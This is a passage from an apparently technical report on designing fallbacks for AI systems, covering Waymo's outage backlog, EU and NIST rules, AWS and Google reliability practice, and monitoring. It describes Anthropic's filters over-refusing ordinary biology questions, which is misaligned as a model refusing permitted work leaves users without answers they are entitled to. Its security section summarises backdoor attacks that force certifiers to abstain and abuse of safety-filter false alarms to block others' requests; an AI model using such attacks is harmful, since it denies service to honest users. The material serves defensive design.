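Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

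Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This is a sound baseline, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that the delayed replies added to congestion in some places. Waymo then paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park, so that it could return them to depots in waves.

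The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. If the staff could answer 40 requests a minute but 60 arrived, 300 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes.

Treating B as constant hides this danger. One car that waits at a junction for a minute delays other drivers very little. Three hundred cars waiting at once can block a city centre, so the loss per car rises with the number that fall back together. A designer who tested one car at one dark signal would have found that the confirmation request caused almost no disruption.

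A power cut that disables traffic lights can also disable the network that carries the cars' requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage disrupted mobile networks too, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could cause obstructions in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that needs a person's permission to move should have a rule for what to do when nobody replies, such as finding a safe place to stop off the main road.

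Waymo says the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals were the main causes of the gridlock. It does not say how many of its cars stopped or for how long, so outsiders cannot judge how much they contributed. Its remedy is to notify the cars of regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also makes each car rely more on its own decisions, which is reasonable at a dark traffic light and would have been disastrous after the Cruise collision. The two situations need different fallbacks, and the software should choose between them using evidence that does not come only from the component in doubt.

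### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people and other systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Companies must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. One option is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans."

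The word "may" means that the Act requires robustness but not a deterministic baseline or any other particular fallback. Its introductory recitals, which help interpret the law but are not binding, describe a fail-safe plan as a mechanism for safely interrupting operation when the system meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*). Stopping the model would satisfy that description, but whether the stop is safe depends on what happens next, as it did with the cars in San Francisco.

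Article 15 also requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A buyer can use that figure as a first estimate of p, though the buyer's own cases may differ from those in the provider's tests.

None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force six days before that deadline. The EU said it postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that will assess compliance were late.

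The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists existing product laws.

| System | Route into the Act | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model that decides eligibility for public benefits | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical alarm that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a factory machine | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; machinery law must include matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
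| Robotaxi | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; vehicle law governs it |
| Card-fraud check | Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring | Generally not at all |

A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so an older benefits model could run for more than three years from now before Article 15 applied to it. The Commission may also relax some requirements for Section A products if the laws covering those products give equal protection.

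The repair desk is a borderline case under Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity. The 2026 regulation excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, but not those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A badly ordered repair list can leave a live power line across the road to a school, so the utility would be wise to assume that Article 15 will apply, even though a vendor might describe the ordering of repairs as efficiency.

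Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published more detailed guidance on meeting the article. It advises providers to build in alerts to the people responsible, and an automatic shutdown if nobody responds within a preset safe time. Organisations that use the system should know its backup plans and have staff who understand them. In one example, a system that assesses complaints to the police runs in several data centres so it stays available if one fails.

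Backup copies that all run the same model protect against an outage but not against a wrong answer. For a model that gives advice, such as the repair desk's, the automatic shutdown should stop the model and leave the baseline running.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One outcome listed in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) is that an organisation has shown that its system is safe and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits." The safety measurements should cover how quickly the organisation responds to failures. Another outcome is a contingency process for failures in high-risk AI systems or data from other companies, which would include an outage at a model provider.

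The framework does not define what failing safely means for a given system, and organisations can choose which of its outcomes to adopt. It may be more useful for deciding whether to use AI at all. The companion guidance in NIST's *Manage* advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits, and notes that AI may not be the right solution for a task. In the expected-loss calculation, this applies when a wrong list has a loss of 1,000, because the baseline alone then has the lowest expected loss.

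NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates from January 2023 and is now under revision. In April 2026, NIST announced a version for critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs this version will address. Its examples include robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors. At the repair desk, that would mean sending out the baseline's order and telling a supervisor that no person or machine has read the callers' reports.

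## What fallback paths cost and how they fail

A warning to the supervisor helps only if the baseline's list has reached the crew. Some experienced engineers doubt that a rarely used fallback path will work when needed. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues against such paths in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, and writes that Amazon almost never uses it.

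### Amazon's case against fallback

Rarely used code is hard to test because testers struggle to reproduce the conditions that trigger it. Gabrielson's simplest example is a program that tries a second way to allocate memory when the first fails. A tester can force the first attempt to fail, but in real use it usually fails because the whole machine is short of memory, so the second method has to work under that shortage too. A service that runs on many machines has far more combinations of failures to test.

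A fallback can also fail, so adding one makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. It may even make the problem worse. A fallback that uses a slower disk in place of memory competes with every other program that needs the disk. Logging an error is harmless once a day, but it can slow or crash a machine if every request starts doing it.

Bugs in rarely used fallback code can stay hidden for years, and by the time the code runs, its programmers have probably forgotten how it works. A similar hidden bug caused a Google outage in June 2025, although it was in a new feature rather than a fallback. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers added a check on customers' quotas on 29 May and released it region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the program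 crashed repeatedly around the world. A blank severity code could similarly crash a sorting rule that had not run since its first test.

Gabrielson also argues that a team should use the fallback all the time if it is more reliable than the main path, and that if it is less reliable, it seems odd to switch to it when something is already going wrong. He has found that engineers usually achieve more by making the main path reliable.

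### The outage of about 2001

Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show an up-to-date shipping speed for every product. The speeds came from a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the website's queries, since some pages listed 25 or more products. Engineers gave each web server a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent query results. They also wrote a fallback that queried the database directly if a server's cache failed.

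This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the web servers were all stuck waiting for it, so no page would load. Amazon's fulfilment centres relied on the same database, and they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

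If the caches had been answering 95% of the queries, for example, the database's load would have risen twentyfold. A test that switched off the cache on one server out of hundreds would have passed.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on how overload spreads between computers, distinguishes latency caches from capacity caches. A service can carry its normal load with an empty latency cache, though more slowly, but not with an empty capacity cache. Amazon's fallback would have been safe only with a latency cache, and Amazon had a capacity cache.

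The same distinction applies to models. The repair desk's sorting rule could easily handle every list without the model. But a company depends on its model for capacity if the model answers 9,900 of its 10,000 daily enquiries and staff answer the other 100.

### Running both paths all the time

For teams that cannot avoid a second path, Gabrielson recommends running both paths continuously and treating their results as equally valid. For example, when a service has both responses, it might choose between them at random. He calls this failover rather than fallback.

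Following the advice literally would increase losses at the repair desk, because the baseline's lists are worse than the model's. In the earlier example, a baseline list has a loss of 10 and the validated system has an average loss of 2.49. Using the baseline on a random 5% of occasions would raise that average by 0.38, or about 15%.

The desk can get much of the benefit without changing where crews go. If it builds a new list before each job, only the first fault on the list matters. Both lists at 07:45 begin with F2, so the software could send the baseline's list and the crew would still go to the same address. Doing this whenever the first faults match would run the baseline's output through the real dispatch program several times a day.

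A utility that rents its model from another company has reason to keep a deterministic baseline, because it can do little to improve that company's reliability. The baseline's list is usually worse than the model's but much better than no list. Paying for a second provider would help in an outage, but perhaps not on a morning when a confusing report makes both models return unusable lists.

### Computing the baseline first

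In *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, AWS also recommends a better design, in which a component keeps doing its core job when something it relies on fails. For instance, a shop's front page can leave out personalised recommendations and still show everything else. The degraded path needs testing and should be much simpler than the normal one.

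The same page also states that "Generally, fallback strategies should be avoided." The two pieces of advice are consistent if the degraded path is what remains when the software skips a step, rather than a separate mechanism that runs only in an emergency.

When a model acts as an adviser, the software can compute the baseline first and treat the model's answer as an optional change to it. If the model fails, the software skips the change. Because the baseline runs on every request, a bug such as crashing on a blank severity code will show up during normal operation, when programmers can fix it, as well as during an outage.

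The baseline's workload is also the same whether the fallback rate is 1% or 100%. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* recommends such systems, which work the same way in normal times and during a failure. It also warns against letting requests bypass a cache when something fails, as Amazon's web servers did in 2001.

Suppose a company receives 200 requests a second, and the baseline needs 50 milliseconds of processor time for each. Running the baseline on every request keeps ten processors busy. Running it only when the model fails, on 2% of requests, takes a fifth of one processor. But during a model outage every request needs the baseline, so demand rises fiftyfold to ten processors. A team that runs the baseline only on failures should therefore still pay for ten processors, and should check that its database and logs can handle the same increase.

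AWS acknowledges that spare capacity costs money. A service that must survive the loss of one data centre needs twice the capacity it normally uses if it runs in two data centres, and one and a half times if it runs in three. This cost is negligible when the baseline is a sorting rule, but when the baseline runs a long search, it may be a reason to choose a simpler one.

Requests waiting for the model also use up capacity. In an example from Google, a service has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second and normally finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests start to hang, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The hanging requests alone would occupy 5,000 threads, so the service runs out of threads and about 80% of all requests fail. With a ten-second limit, the service would need only 595 threads, and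 the other 95% of requests would be unaffected. A model that handles a small share of a service's requests can therefore make most of the others fail if the time limit is too long.

Computing the baseline first has little benefit for a gate, because its baseline is to refuse, which takes almost no computing. The work falls on whoever handles the refused cases.

### When the baseline is a team of people

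Nobody can afford to have people work through every case in case the model fails. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give a simple formula for the average cost of a case when the fallback runs only after the model has declined to answer:

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback

The abstention rate a is the share of cases that go to the fallback. When the fallback is a person, a case can easily take a thousand times as long as it takes the model, so a determines almost all of the total time.

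Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day and a person needs two minutes to review one.

| Abstention rate | Cases for review | Time needed | Reviewers needed, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 minutes | 1 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 100 hours | 17 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 333 hours | 56 |

Suppose a company processes 10,000 cases a day, of which 1% normally fall back to human review. It employs one reviewer, who can handle 180 cases a day. If the fallback rate reaches 30% for a single day, 2,820 cases will be left over. The reviewer has time for only 80 extra cases on each normal day, so the backlog will take about 35 working days to clear.

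*READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies decide whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use, notes that an abstention rate alone doesn't show what happens to the cases the model passes to human reviewers. It therefore tests the human review as part of the system.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. The company in the example could send its reviewer the 180 most serious cases and give the rest a cautious standard answer, if one exists and customers can ask for a review.

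Waymo's remote staff faced a surge of this kind during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Koopman, the vehicle-safety expert who reconstructed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that it seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, so one agent for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day. But if every car sent a request at once and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

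Outsiders cannot check how much spare capacity such teams have. Seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, answered questions from US senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The staff may also depend on the system that has failed. In February 2017, a login failure at Google signed millions of people out of their accounts, and requests for manual account recovery rose tenfold. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, reports that the engineers had expected to coordinate through Google's own chat and video services, which needed the same logins. A utility whose dispatchers would take over from the model should check that they can still see the faults and phone the crew.

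### Fallback that outsiders trigger

Lorenz and colleagues devised their formula to explain a security problem. They studied certifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an input would not change a model's answer. If the proof fails, the system discards the answer and uses its fallback. They showed that an attacker who tampered with a model's training could make the proofs fail on chosen inputs, reducing the share that passed by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier never issued a false guarantee, but the attack caused harm by sending most of the inputs to the fallback.

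Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends those with uncertain results to human reviewers. If an attacker causes many uncertain results, the reviewers fall behind and honest developers cannot release their updates. In the company with 10,000 cases a day, raising the abstention rate from 1% to 30% would have the same effect.

The experiments used small image-recognition networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies found similar weaknesses in other kinds of systems. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that attackers can exploit a safety filter's false alarms to block other people's legitimate requests. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) finds that when a system chooses which model or expert should handle each case, an attacker can influence that choice.

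Running a baseline that needs little compute on every request removes most of the overload problem, because falling back to it adds no work. The results can still get worse, though. Someone who could make the repair desk's model fail on a chosen morning would return repairs to the baseline's order, which reaches the ventilator too late. The fallback should also be no more permissive than the model. Otherwise, people whose requests the model would refuse will have a reason to make the model fail.

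When a fallback uses a lot of resources, the operator can limit how much of it any one source may use. Google suggests a similar limit for ordinary overload, such as letting one client occupy at most 25% of a service's threads. Operators can also discourage abuse by charging for requests. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has replied, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but honest users are sometimes charged for requests blocked by mistake.

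### When nobody notices

A fallback that works well can hide the failure that triggered it. Suppose the utility's password for the model service expires. Every fifteen minutes the call fails, the desk uses the baseline's order, and the crew receives a complete list. No page shows an error. The utility could go months without any benefit from the model, and might learn of the problem only after a crew reaches someone too late.

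*CascadeLedger* (2026) measured a similar effect in software that tries a small language model first and passes harder requests to a large one. When the researchers made the large model unavailable, the software still answered between 99.1% and 99.9% of requests, almost the same as before, so a dashboard that counted only answers would not have revealed the problem. But the highest failure rate among the five rules for passing requests on rose from 1.2% to 60.8%, and the best task score fell from 0.72 to 0.66.

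Standard monitoring can also miss this kind of failure. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in which two requests from one conversation arrived together. Both read the same history, and each saved its own updated copy, so the second save erased what the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete history. Every request returned a success code, and the engineers found the fault only because a separate test of conversation quality showed unexplained drops.

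*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) combines the experiences of several companies into one example. A model began to write longer answers, which were all still valid but took up storage and slowed the service. The team had no alert for answer length and noticed only after three weeks, when someone reviewed a backlog of support requests.

Users may be unable to tell whether an answer came from the model or the fallback. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Although this fallback was not a deterministic baseline, it raised the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

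An average score can almost completely hide such switches to an older model. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with the older model's answers included and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Some AI researchers objected to the filters on work to develop new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by making those fallbacks visible and having its programming interface return a reason. For its later Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, so a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. The repair desk needs a similar label on each list, stating whether the model or the baseline produced the order.

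### What to record and when to raise an alarm

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate, by cause | An outage, an expired password or a change in the model's format | Wrong lists that pass the checks |
| Disagreement between the model and the baseline | A model that adds nothing, or one that has changed its behaviour | Which of the two is right |
| Quality on sampled cases | Valid-but-wrong outputs | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

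As in RouteBR's records, the desk's software should count each cause of fallback separately: missing, late and unreadable answers, unknown faults, and lists that no longer match the database. It should also count the lists it repaired by dropping an entry, because the fallback rate doesn't include them.

Measuring the fallback rate can take little code. One company's gateway searches a catalogue of tools for AI agents. If the search service fails, the gateway gives the agent the whole catalogue and logs a warning. The software calculates the fallback rate by dividing the number of these warnings by the number of completed searches over a recent period (*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, 2026).

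The alarm threshold depends on how often the model normally fails. If the desk's model fails on 1% of lists at random, three failures in a row should happen by chance about once in a million sequences of three. An alarm after three failures would therefore almost always mean a real fault, and it would sound within 45 minutes. The desk should also have an alarm for when the day's count falls short of the usual 96 lists, because if the program that requests the lists stops running, it will record no fallbacks.

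Code can measure disagreement by counting the pairs of faults that the two lists put in opposite orders. Six faults make 15 pairs. The good model list from the first morning reverses two of them, because it moves F4 ahead of F5 and F1. The plausible but wrong list reverses four. If the count stays at zero for a week, the model may be copying the baseline, or a bug may be discarding its answers. A sudden rise might follow a storm or an update to the model.

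Only a person or a later outcome can show which list was better. A dispatcher who has time to judge ten lists a week should pick mostly cases where the two lists disagree, plus a few where they agree, in case both missed the same gas leak.

The log needs enough detail to reconstruct a decision. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), which is about AI that adjusts treatment during clinical studies, recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs, the state of the system, and every error, all with synchronised timestamps. The desk's log would then contain callers' medical details, so the utility should restrict access to the log and limit how long it keeps the entries.

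Alarms can fail too. *Evaluation Blindness* lists alerts that reach the wrong team and known failures that have no written instructions. If the logging service goes down, AWS advises that the business should usually keep operating, but not for long without records. At the desk, the crew would still go out, and a separate system would alert the supervisor.

### Testing with deliberate faults

Teams can test a fallback by causing the failure themselves. In a test of *SIGMA* (2026), a traffic-control system that uses a language model to set priorities, the researchers made the model fail at random in a chosen share of runs. The controller kept working without the model's priorities, and its performance moved steadily towards that of the simpler version as failures became more common.

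That result is reassuring but limited. Each run used the model either throughout or not at all, so the average had to lie between the two versions' scores. The test could not show whether switching partway through a run causes problems, or what happens when many junctions lose the model at once.

The repair desk would need at least these tests:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
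| No answer | Block the connection to the model | The baseline's list goes out on time and an alarm follows |
| Late answer | Hold the reply for 14 seconds | The desk ignores it and keeps the first list |
| Unknown fault | Replace F4 with F9 in the reply | The validator logs F9, and the list still contains F4 |
| Wrong order | Put the gas leak last | The validator accepts it, so a limit or a sampled review has to deal with it |
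| Mass failure | Block the model for every user at the busiest hour | Every request gets a baseline result and nothing else slows down |

The last test would have exposed Amazon's mistake. A team can first run it on a copy of the system with recorded traffic, then on the live system at a quiet time with staff standing by. Walcer and colleagues recommend having a simple way to undo any risky change before making it. They also describe a Google Calendar outage in which the engineers had tested plenty, but along a different path from the one real users followed.

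Human reviewers need similar tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known bad outputs to the cases reviewers are asked to approve and counting how many they catch. A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of errors, at 95% confidence.

Some designs make failures easier to find than others. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that, when a tool fails, either finds another route or openly passes the problem to a language model, so operators can count both. A comparison design silently skipped a step in 3 of 19 test scenarios, and only checking the finished work against the original request would have revealed the omission.

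### Standing costs

The utility pays for the fallback even if it never runs. In the loss formula's first example, the validator, baseline and switching rule together save 2.51 per list compared with the model alone, so they are worth keeping only if they cost less than that per list.

Most of this cost is probably maintenance. If the utility adds water leaks to its list of faults, programmers have to update the baseline, the validator and the model's instructions, then test them together. A baseline is easy to neglect because customers rarely complain about it while the model is working. AWS reminds teams to keep default values up to date and test them.

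Most of the added delay comes from waiting for the model, not from the sort or the validity check. Retries lengthen that delay and can prolong an outage. Pandey and Singh saw 100 programs retry at the same fixed interval after a brief error at a model provider. Each time, the programs together exceeded the provider's limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Google warns that if three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one user action can lead to 64 requests, so only one layer should retry.

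False rejections waste some of what the model could have contributed. At first, the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filters and caused a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise filter reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% two months later. The company temporarily accepted a high false-rejection rate to release the model sooner, which is reasonable if it keeps measuring the rate and works to lower it.

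The loss of human skill is the hardest problem to notice. A dispatcher who has approved the model's lists for two years may have forgotten how to prioritize twelve faults after a storm, and a new one may never have learned. The utility would rely on these dispatchers in a long outage, when they would have the most cases to handle and the least practice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends practising regularly without the machine and measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. If a reviewer never overrules a model known to make mistakes, the review is not working. At the repair desk, each dispatcher could spend an hour a month putting old lists in order by hand, including a few from storms, and compare the results with what the crews later found.
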